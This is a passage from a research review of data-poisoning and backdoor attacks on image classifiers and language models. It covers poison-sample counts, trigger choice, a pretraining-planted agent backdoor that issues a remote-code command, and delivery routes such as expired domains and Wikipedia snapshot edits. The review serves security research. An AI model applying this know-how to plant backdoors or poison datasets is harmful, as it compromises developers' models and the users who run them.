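Some of Gu and colleagues' results required more than poisoned data. In some of the MNIST runs, they had to change training settings before the network would learn the poisoned images, which an outsider could not do. In their best-known result on reuse, a customer retrains the last layers of the backdoored network on clean Swedish signs. With poisoning alone, the Swedish network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 70.2% on triggered signs for an honestly trained network. The drop of about 25 points reported in the paper's abstract occurred only after the attacker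 had also multiplied some of the weights by hand.

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) later repeated the basic attack without these privileges. They used a standard network and training recipe on CIFAR-10 and found that poisoning 75 of the 50,000 images (0.15%) made the attack very effective.

### Fifty-seven photographs among 600,000

By then Chen and colleagues had shown that an attacker could succeed without interfering with the training run. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people from YouTube. To imitate an attacker who has seen neither the training set nor the test set, they made the poisoned samples from images in neither. They trained DeepID, a face recognition network, in the usual way. When trained on clean data, it identified 97.83% of the test images correctly. They counted an answer only if the network's confidence was above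 85%, which makes their attack success rates somewhat conservative.

Their narrowest attack needed just five poisoned samples, all slight variations of one photograph of a person. In ten repetitions, the network always identified new variations of that photograph as the target person, and clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. Five samples may suffice because the backdoor only has to work for one photograph and near copies of it.

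A backdoor that anyone can trigger by wearing a particular pair of glasses succeeded about 90% of the time with 57 poisoned samples, and clean accuracy was between 97.5% and 98.0%. The poisoned samples made up less than 0.01% of the dataset, so a reviewer who drew 100 images at random would almost certainly have seen none of them. But the average person in the dataset has only about 470 images, so the 57 samples would make up roughly a tenth of the pictures under the target person's name. A reviewer who looked through those pictures would probably have come across several.

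The figure of about 50 samples also depends on choosing a good trigger. Chen and colleagues tried glasses so faint in the training images that people would hardly notice them. With purple sunglasses, 57 samples still gave a success rate above 90%, but with large black-framed reading glasses the same number gave 7.25%. The attack needed about ten times as many samples to work as well with the reading glasses, and at 577 samples every pair they tried exceeded 90%. The researchers suspect that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face.

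Five friends then posed for photographs wearing real glasses. With sunglasses, the attack's success rate was 100% for two of them with 40 poisoned samples, but stayed below 100% for the other three even with 200. Each rate is based on five photographs of one person, so it can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. The photographs show that the attack can work on a person in front of a camera, but there are too few to measure how reliably it does.

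### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

All of these attacks used dirty-label poisoning, so a reviewer who opened a poisoned picture would see, for example, a truck labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues noted that such pictures tend to stand out even in crude checks, and asked whether an attacker could succeed without false labels.

Adding the trigger only to pictures of birds, without changing their labels, hardly works because the network can rely on the birds instead of the trigger. When this approach was tested on ten classes, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of them, even with 1,250 of the 5,000 pictures in a class poisoned.

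Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder for a network to recognise. They altered each picture slightly before adding the trigger, so that a person still saw a bird but the trigger became the easier clue for the network. Their measurements during training indicate that the network learned the trigger and largely ignored the birds. It soon fitted the poisoned pictures well, but its error on the same pictures without the trigger stayed high throughout training.

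With 75 altered pictures, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes. All the poisoned pictures inspected at this level of alteration still matched their labels. When the trigger was also made faint, so that the pictures looked almost untouched, the attack needed at least 300, or 0.6%. An attacker who wants both correct labels and an inconspicuous trigger therefore needs roughly four times as many poisoned samples as the dirty-label attack needed on the same dataset.

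Clean accuracy did not appear to change except when every picture in a class was poisoned. The network then relied completely on the trigger and misclassified all the clean test pictures of that class, which any test set would reveal.

The attacker in the main experiments knew more than Chen and colleagues' attacker did. He knew the victim's architecture and training procedure and had access to similar data. When Turner and colleagues prepared the pictures with a different architecture and dataset, the attack was weaker but could still succeed.

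A reviewer could in principle still spot the trigger in these pictures. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes an attack that prevents this too. The poisoned pictures show the target class, carry the right label and contain no visible trigger, because the attacker keeps the trigger secret until he uses it on the finished model. A similarity in the network's internal features, which a person cannot see, links the pictures to the trigger. Checking labels would catch neither kind of attack, so a reviewer would have to consider what else the network could learn from each picture.

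### Experiments from 2026

Recent work has mostly assumed that the attack works and measured what affects its strength. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, presented at a conference in March, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of the training data. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They tested three older kinds of classifier: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both separate classes with flat boundaries, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The trigger was a visible white square.

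The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in all 18 combinations of dataset, model and poison fraction. On MNIST, clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.15 percentage points. The largest drop on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 points, for the linear support vector machine at 20% poison. With 2,000 test images, the standard error on Fashion-MNIST is a little under one point, so the developer could have noticed the 3.3-point drop but hardly any of the others. Khan and Abusaqer used only one random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

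For comparison, they also gave random images wrong labels without adding a trigger. Mislabelling 20% of the images lowered logistic regression's test score on MNIST by 7 points, but the random forest never lost more than 0.75 points on either dataset. When a model is robust to wrong labels, a stable test score is therefore weak evidence even against crude mislabelling.

These poison fractions are very high. In a balanced dataset with ten classes, relabelling 20% of the images to one class roughly triples the size of that class, and anyone who counted the labels would notice. The study therefore shows that simple classifiers can learn a backdoor too, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who has to stay hidden.

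In a paper that appeared in August 2026, Yang and colleagues asked which images an attacker should poison if he can poison only a few. With 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and a small patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 81.2% of the time on average over five runs. With 20 images chosen by their selection method, it succeeded 98.3% of the time. On Imagenette, a set of about 9,400 photographs in ten classes, choosing 23 images carefully raised the rate from 68.3% to 96.1%. Results also varied less between runs, with the standard deviation falling from 14.7 points to 1.7.

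These gains make poison counts from older experiments poor safety limits. A developer who read that random poisoning with 20 images fails about a fifth of the time would underestimate an attacker who chooses images well, but that attacker needs a copy of the clean training set.

The table compares clean accuracy with attack success across these studies. "Before" is the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

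| Study | Dataset and attack | Poisoned samples | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | MNIST, every digit read as the next | 10% was enough | 99.5% → 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Gu and colleagues | Traffic signs, yellow square | – | 90.0% → 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Gu and colleagues | Traffic signs, bomb picture | – | 90.0% → 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Faces, one photograph | 5 of about 600,000 | 97.8% → 97.5–97.9% | 100% |
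| Chen and colleagues | Faces, glasses | 57 of about 600,000 | 97.8% → 97.5–98.0% | about 90% |
| Turner and colleagues | CIFAR-10, correct labels | 75 of 50,000 | 87%, no apparent change | over 50% for half the classes |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, random choice | 20 of 50,000 | 94.4% → 94.3% | 81.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, selected images | 20 of 50,000 | 94.4% → 94.5% | 98.3% |
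| Yang and colleagues | Imagenette, selected images | 23 of about 9,400 | 82.0% → 82.0% | 96.1% |
| Khan and Abusaqer | MNIST, random forest | 5% | 94.8% → 94.8% | 100% |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 5% | 76.7% → 76.2% | 99.3% |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 10% | 76.7% → 76.4% | 99.5% |
| Khan and Abusaqer | Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 20% | 76.7% → 73.4% | 99.4% |

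Clean accuracy is almost useless for predicting attack success here. The two CIFAR-10 attacks by Yang and colleagues differ by 17 points in success rate, and the more successful one has slightly higher clean accuracy.

### How results change with dataset, model and training recipe

The success rates in the table depend on the setup, and several of the same studies show how much they can vary. Yang and colleagues kept their 20 selected CIFAR-10 images and varied the victim's training. With SGD, the most basic optimiser, the attack succeeded between 92.6% and 98.3% of the time, depending on the other settings. With Adam, another common optimiser, it succeeded between 86.3% and 91.8% of the time. Success rates were at least 97% on three convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, and about 90% on a small transformer. The target class mattered most when the attacker chose images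 at random, with a success rate of only about 45% for one of the ten classes.

The same trigger can be weaker or stronger on a different model. Chen and colleagues repeated their attacks on VGG-Face, a network pretrained on a large clean set of faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. A cartoon image blended into the photographs reached a 95.7% attack success rate with 230 poisoned samples on DeepID, but needed 1,154 to reach 92.7% on VGG-Face. A random noise pattern reached 97.4% with 115 samples on DeepID and 99.9% with 11 on VGG-Face. Starting from a clean pretrained model is therefore not a dependable protection.

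The dataset has a similar effect on attacks with correct labels. Following Turner and colleagues, *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper about a defence, poisoned a quarter of the target class, or 2.5% of the training set. Without the defence, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST.

Common training practices can also stop an attack by accident. Many developers use data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of their images. Turner and colleagues found that augmentation made their original trigger essentially useless. After they redesigned the trigger, augmentation increased its success rate. They could see the first version fail, but an outside attacker sees neither the training run nor its result, so he has to guess the training setup well enough to test the attack on a copy of it. Published success rates usually come from attacks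 that researchers could adjust, so an attacker with one attempt may do worse.

In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six attacks by their effects inside the network during training rather than by their success rates. They used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, to track how much the network's last hidden layer retained about the input image and about the network's output. Their score is the average gap between the target class and the other classes on these measures, so a low score means the poisoned class looks similar to the others inside the network. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, a visible patch had the lowest score of the six, 0.28, and an invisible trigger had the highest, 0.55. A trigger that is hard for human reviewers to see may therefore leave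 clearer traces in the network.

Liu and colleagues describe the visible patch as generally the least conspicuous to the model, but it had the lowest score in only one of their three settings. Its score rose to 0.48 when they cut the poison fraction to 1%, and to 0.53 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. An attack with correct labels scored lower in both of those settings, but it poisoned a different share of the data, so the comparison is loose. The measurement also required adding random noise inside the networks, which made them somewhat different from those a developer would train.

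The effect of scale is also unknown. Chen and colleagues' training set of 600,000 images is the largest in these experiments, and the others used 100,000 or fewer. Khan and Abusaqer cite a 2021 benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues that also found large differences between training procedures, architectures and datasets. Readers therefore cannot tell from the table how many poisoned samples a larger image collection would need, though none of this suggests that backdoors fail on larger collections.

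Most of these success rates also come from tests in which software added the planned trigger to each test image, and small departures from that trigger can change the result greatly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, glasses other than those in the poisoned samples never activated the backdoor, so a developer who suspected glasses but tested the wrong pair would have seen a normal model. Turner and colleagues experimented with faint triggers. Wherever the faint version worked on more than 20% of test images, a fully visible version of the same trigger raised the rate to essentially 100%. A developer who copied a faint trigger exactly from the poisoned images and measured a 25% success rate could therefore have a model whose backdoor works nearly every time for an attacker who uses the visible version.

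## Controlled experiments on language models

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, most of it from the public web. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant or an agent by training it on much smaller sets of examples, which they usually choose themselves. Anyone who publishes text online may be able to get it into the pretraining corpus, but an attacker's text would be a tiny part of that corpus, and whatever it teaches the model has to survive post-training.

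Researchers used to measure the attacker's data as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), the attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. Before post-training, the poisoned models with 7 billion parameters showed the planted behaviours almost perfectly, such as recommending the attacker's preferred brand of printer. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), 0.1% would be 260 million tokens. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison, because they are usually trained on more text.

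### 250 documents in corpora of very different sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They trained 72 models in total, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and three random seeds for each combination.

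The attacker could add documents to the corpus but had no control over the training run. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test it, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a perplexity increase above 50 with the trigger as noticeable gibberish. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size and amount of training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

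The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger model. The backdoors also began to work after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

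Under Seddik and Seddik's formula, a backdoor needs a stronger trigger as the poisoned share of the data falls, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. It may have kept working because larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the falling share. Results from the 72 models can't rule this out, because model size and the amount of clean data mostly grew together. Among models of the same size, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

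Better evidence comes from experiments that used the same model throughout. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open model family with published intermediate versions. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

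However, the number of poisoned samples needed depends on the setup. In one Pythia experiment, planting the backdoor required about four fully poisoned batches, or roughly 4,000 samples, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. Poisoning is less efficient when the samples are packed this densely. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that samples sharing an update are therefore partly wasted.

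### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. To poison this dataset, an attacker needs access to a supplier or contractor, or has to publish a dataset that developers choose to use. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it refused harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned samples when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

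They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the language-switching backdoor reached an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned samples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than dataset size. At 16 times the lowest setting, the attack needed 20 samples instead of 90.

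Other models needed far more poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to answer in German from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Gemma-3-4b-it, trained on 30,000 examples, showed no effect with 750 poisoned examples. Its average peak rate was 4.7% with 1,500 and 42.7% with 3,000.

Dataset size also mattered when poisoned examples were scarce. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one of them. With 1,500, the peak rate stayed between 42% and 62% for all amounts of clean data up to 400,000 examples. The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough therefore seems to hold far above a model's threshold, but less reliably close to it.

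### When the poisoned dataset raises the score

Souly and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned Llama models 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test. The original model answered 95% correctly. Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples lowered this to 50%, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples that included 100 poisoned ones lowered it to 75%. The poisoned model also did better than the clean one on two other tests, possibly because its training data was more varied. A developer who chose between the two datasets by these scores would have picked the poisoned one.

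In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which the attacker supplies data that improves a model's benchmark score, giving developers a reason to adopt it. They used three benchmarks, two models and five attack scenarios, for a total of 30 configurations. The benchmarks were MMLU, which tests general knowledge; TweetEval, which they used to test the classification of tweets as positive, neutral or negative; and FalseReject, which measures whether a model answers harmless questions on sensitive topics. The benchmark score rose in all 30 configurations, with attack success rates between 82.33% and 100% and poison fractions from 2% to 10%.

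Only six of the 30 are training-only poisoning, with an honest test set.

| Task | Model | Benchmark score, before → after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 3B | 61.3% → 63.6% | 95.8% |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 4B | 55.5% → 59.1% | 100% |
| TweetEval | Qwen2.5 3B | 56.5% → 73.8% | 99.7% |
| TweetEval | Gemma 3 4B | 52.0% → 72.6% | 100% |
| FalseReject | Qwen2.5 3B | 53.0% → 90.3% | 91.7% |
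| FalseReject | Gemma 3 4B | 50.2% → 86.6% | 99.7% |

In the other 24 configurations, the attacker controls the test data, either alone or along with the training data. In 18 of them, the attacker poisons the test set and the developer trains the model on its questions or on paraphrases of them. In the remaining six, the attacker poisons the training data and plants a shortcut to the right answers in both sets. Some of these models scored 100%, but a model that has trained on the test questions or learned the shortcut would score well anyway. These results show that an attacker can corrupt a benchmark, but they provide little evidence about whether a test set the attacker hasn't tampered with can miss a backdoor.

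The six training-only results don't show that poison improves a model either. Wu and colleagues measured each gain against a model that had not trained on the supplied data, the great majority of which was genuine. When they increased the poison fraction in this scenario, the gains shrank on all three tasks. The genuine examples therefore probably raised the score while the poisoned ones lowered it a little, so a clean copy of the same dataset would probably have raised it more. A developer who has only the poisoned copy can't make that comparison and sees only that the model has improved.

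On FalseReject, she also could not have seen the backdoor in her test results, because it made the model refuse harmless questions on two topics that the test did not cover.

Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so their smallest gain is less certain than the others. It was 2.3 points on 5,000 MMLU questions, where each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The attack success rates are far too high to be due to chance, and they are consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that planting a backdoor during fine-tuning takes few poisoned samples. On TweetEval, 100 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate of at least 99%.

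### What further clean training removes

A backdoor learned from web data during pretraining has to persist through a good deal of clean data in post-training. Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into earlier batches. They compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about why the rate varied.

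The extra training also made one backdoor more precise. At first, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes activated it, but they soon stopped doing so. A tester who tried approximate triggers would have been more likely to find the backdoor before the clean training than after it.

When the Llama model was fine-tuned on all its poisoned samples first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's attack success rate fell almost to zero.

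Souly and colleagues then simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero on Pythia, and 100 examples brought it below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would have such examples only by luck or because the attacker chose a behaviour she already trains against, such as complying with harmful requests.

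According to Souly and colleagues' summary of *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training, while those that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. This may be because ordinary safety training includes many refusals but no examples of how to respond sensibly to an unknown trigger.

Further training on clean data may do little to remove a backdoor if the data doesn't address the planted behaviour. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The attack's success rate was 81% before further fine-tuning on clean data and 80% afterwards. In another model, training on preferences between answers lowered the rate from 60% to 56%.

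The gibberish experiments provide only limited evidence about deployed models. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured harmful compliance then, since a model without safety training will continue a harmful text without any trigger. But gibberish is a simple collapse of the model's output that a user would notice at once. They say they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

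### A backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through a complete post-training pipeline, which turned their models into agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent issued a command that would let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

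The attacker in this study can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens, and doesn't know the architecture, the training recipe or the format in which the finished agent receives its instructions. Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then post-trained the models on clean data only, first on about 144,000 example answers, then on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on 200 tasks with automatic checks.

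Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker must insert into something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, namely file paths that contain a particular company's name. The agent encounters these paths when it works on that company's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training.

The agent made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 prompts. The main results count a prompt as a success if any of the 32 attempts contained the harmful command. The table also gives the share of individual attempts that contained it, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

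| Trigger | Parameters | Single attempt | Any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) |
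| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |

Hu and colleagues prefer the figure for 32 attempts because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to a particular user on one occasion. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it is about half the 32-attempt figure with ordinary text and about a sixth with the rare string.

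The 32 attempts are also far from independent. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs with the rare string, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt on every prompt had that chance, the backdoor would have worked at least once on about 73% of prompts, but it did so on only 20%. It must work fairly often on some prompts and almost never on others, so even a tester who knew the trigger could miss the backdoor by trying the wrong prompts.

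Poisoned and clean models performed almost the same on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks when trained with poisoned data and 58.3% when trained without it. After post-training, the poisoned agents began 67.2% of commands correctly and got 11.5% exactly right, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent. That test had 300 requests, so the standard error on the share of commands begun correctly is almost three percentage points. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the clean models never issued it.

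Post-training made the backdoor more effective. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-text trigger issued the harmful command for 30.2% of prompts on average, with a range of 1.3% to 85.0% across runs. The average rose to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and barely changed in the next two. Hu and colleagues explain that the rate was lower before post-training because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A developer who tested for the backdoor right after pretraining could therefore have got a misleadingly low result.

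The form of the poisoned documents made an even larger difference. The table shows results for documents that state the link between trigger and action as a fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that imitate conversations in which an assistant takes the action. With those, the 4-billion-parameter model took the action at least once in 32 attempts only 3.2% of the time when the trigger was ordinary text, and 0.0% of the time when it was the rare string. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean conversations in post-training easily overwrite an imitated response but do not correct a false belief. The more effective documents also look more like normal text, which makes them harder to filter out.

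### Comparing the two budgets

Hu and colleagues' main experiments poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. That is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also trained 4-billion-parameter models with less poison, using the rare string. Their lowest rate for this comparison was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to Souly and colleagues' total but spread over 2,500 shorter documents.

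At that rate, the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. With 20 times as much poison, the rates fell to 0.8% and 0.04%. More poison should not weaken the attack, and Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise because they ran each of these experiments only once. In five further runs with 250 documents, the finished agents never issued the command.

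About the same number of tokens therefore made a 13-billion-parameter model reliably produce gibberish but had a barely measurable effect on a 4-billion-parameter agent. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who claimed that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, not that it is the same for every behaviour. But 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor. The two studies differ in the planted behaviour, the form of the poison and the amount of post-training, so they can't show which of these made the agent harder to backdoor.

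The runs with less poison also complicate the finding that success grows with model size. With the rare string and 50,000 documents, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The larger models had more clean text to dilute the poison, and each figure comes from one run, so either dilution or chance could explain the drop at 4 billion. The main experiments are better evidence because each average covers three runs and all sizes had the same token budget, but the ranges for neighbouring sizes still overlap in three of the four comparisons.

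### Do larger models keep more of what an attacker plants?

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They estimated how much text injected through web comments reaches a training corpus. They also pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data poisoned to favour one of two rivals, such as one carmaker over another, then fine-tuned them on clean instructions and conversations. The planted preference had no trigger, so it is not a backdoor, but it has to survive post-training as a backdoor does.

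With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, pretrained models of every size chose the attacker's favourite 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After the clean fine-tuning, the difference was 7.4 points for the smallest model, 0.9 for the 709-million-parameter model and 2.6 for the largest. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, even though the larger models were trained on more poisoned tokens. Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

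The two studies differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | One harmful command | Preference for one of two rivals |
| Trigger | Yes | No |
| Most effective or only poison format | Statements in prose | Questions with answers |
| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | 100 million at every size | About 2.6 million to 52 million |
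| Measure | Commands the agent writes | Which of two given answers is more probable |
| Trend after post-training | Stronger in larger models | Weaker in larger models |

The trigger is probably the most important difference. A brand preference affects answers to ordinary questions, which clean post-training also changes, but post-training data that never contains the trigger cannot reach a triggered behaviour. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who fine-tuned triggered backdoors into models and found that larger models were more likely to keep them. Still, no one has isolated the trigger's effect by planting the same preference with and without a trigger in otherwise identical models.

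The poison format may explain why so little of the preference survived. Graf and colleagues used three formats, two that labelled the question and the answer and one that didn't. All three resemble the imitated conversations that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. At 1.3 billion parameters, the preference from the unlabelled format disappeared after fine-tuning. But the format can't easily explain the opposite trends, because even the imitated conversations worked slightly better in Hu and colleagues' largest model than in their smaller ones.

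Differences in measurement matter too, though they don't obviously favour either side. A model can assign one answer a higher probability than another without ever writing it. Wu and colleagues saw a large gap between probability and output when they poisoned preference training instead of ordinary fine-tuning. After training, their two models gave the attacker's response the higher probability in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts they produced the planted behaviour only 30% and 7% of the time. Comparing probabilities can reveal effects that rarely appear in a model's output. The small effects that remained in Graf and colleagues' larger models might therefore be even harder to notice in use.

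Finally, both trends may hold for the sizes tested. The studies overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues' highest success rates come from a model three times as large as any in Graf and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but they haven't tested this. They also left out the training on mostly high-quality text that many developers now do between pretraining and post-training, so its effect on such a backdoor is unknown.

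## How altered data reaches real training sets

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned samples into the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to publish them somewhere and get a developer to collect them. Earlier research on poisoning mostly took this step for granted. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They found that an attacker can sometimes know in advance that his content will end up in a dataset, either because the dataset consists of links or because it uses snapshots of websites that anyone can edit.

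### Links that outlive their websites

Everyone who downloads CIFAR-10 gets the same pictures. Many of the much larger datasets behind recent image models are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing billions of images is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Each developer downloads the pictures from the original websites, which may happen years after the curators collected the list. Whoever controls an address can replace the picture there without changing the list. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the developer see different versions of the same dataset.

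An attacker can gain control of a web address without breaking into the site, because website owners rent their domain names and anyone can take over a name when its owner stops paying. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. The table shows five of the ten datasets, and its last two columns give minimum estimates.

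| Dataset | Released | Links | Pictures on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

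At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M by buying lapsed domains for about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but COYO-700M was exposed on the day it was released. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the first websites they visited had already disappeared.

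This attack matters mainly if people still download the pictures instead of using old copies. To find out how many did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering them only with error messages. They counted a download only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains, including at least one from each domain. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

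Carlini and colleagues also tested whether such an attack would affect a model. The attacker can't change the captions in the list, but he can make a correct caption wrong by swapping the picture. They replaced pictures in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with text. For each of ten target words, they chose one unrelated picture and substituted it for 1,000 pictures whose captions contained the word. The model gave six of the ten pictures the attacker's label. In a second test, the safety filter of an image generator wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Each attack used 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset.

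This was targeted poisoning without a trigger. It shows that poisoned pictures delivered through expired domains can change a model, but it doesn't measure how many a backdoor would need.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity checks, so it exposes no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. The reply matters more to a developer who downloads one of these datasets.

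### Edits that last until the snapshot

An attacker can get altered text into training data by editing a Wikipedia article shortly before the software copies it for a snapshot. Developers normally train on these snapshots, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month, rather than on the live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if they remove a malicious edit after the article has been copied, the edit stays in the snapshot.

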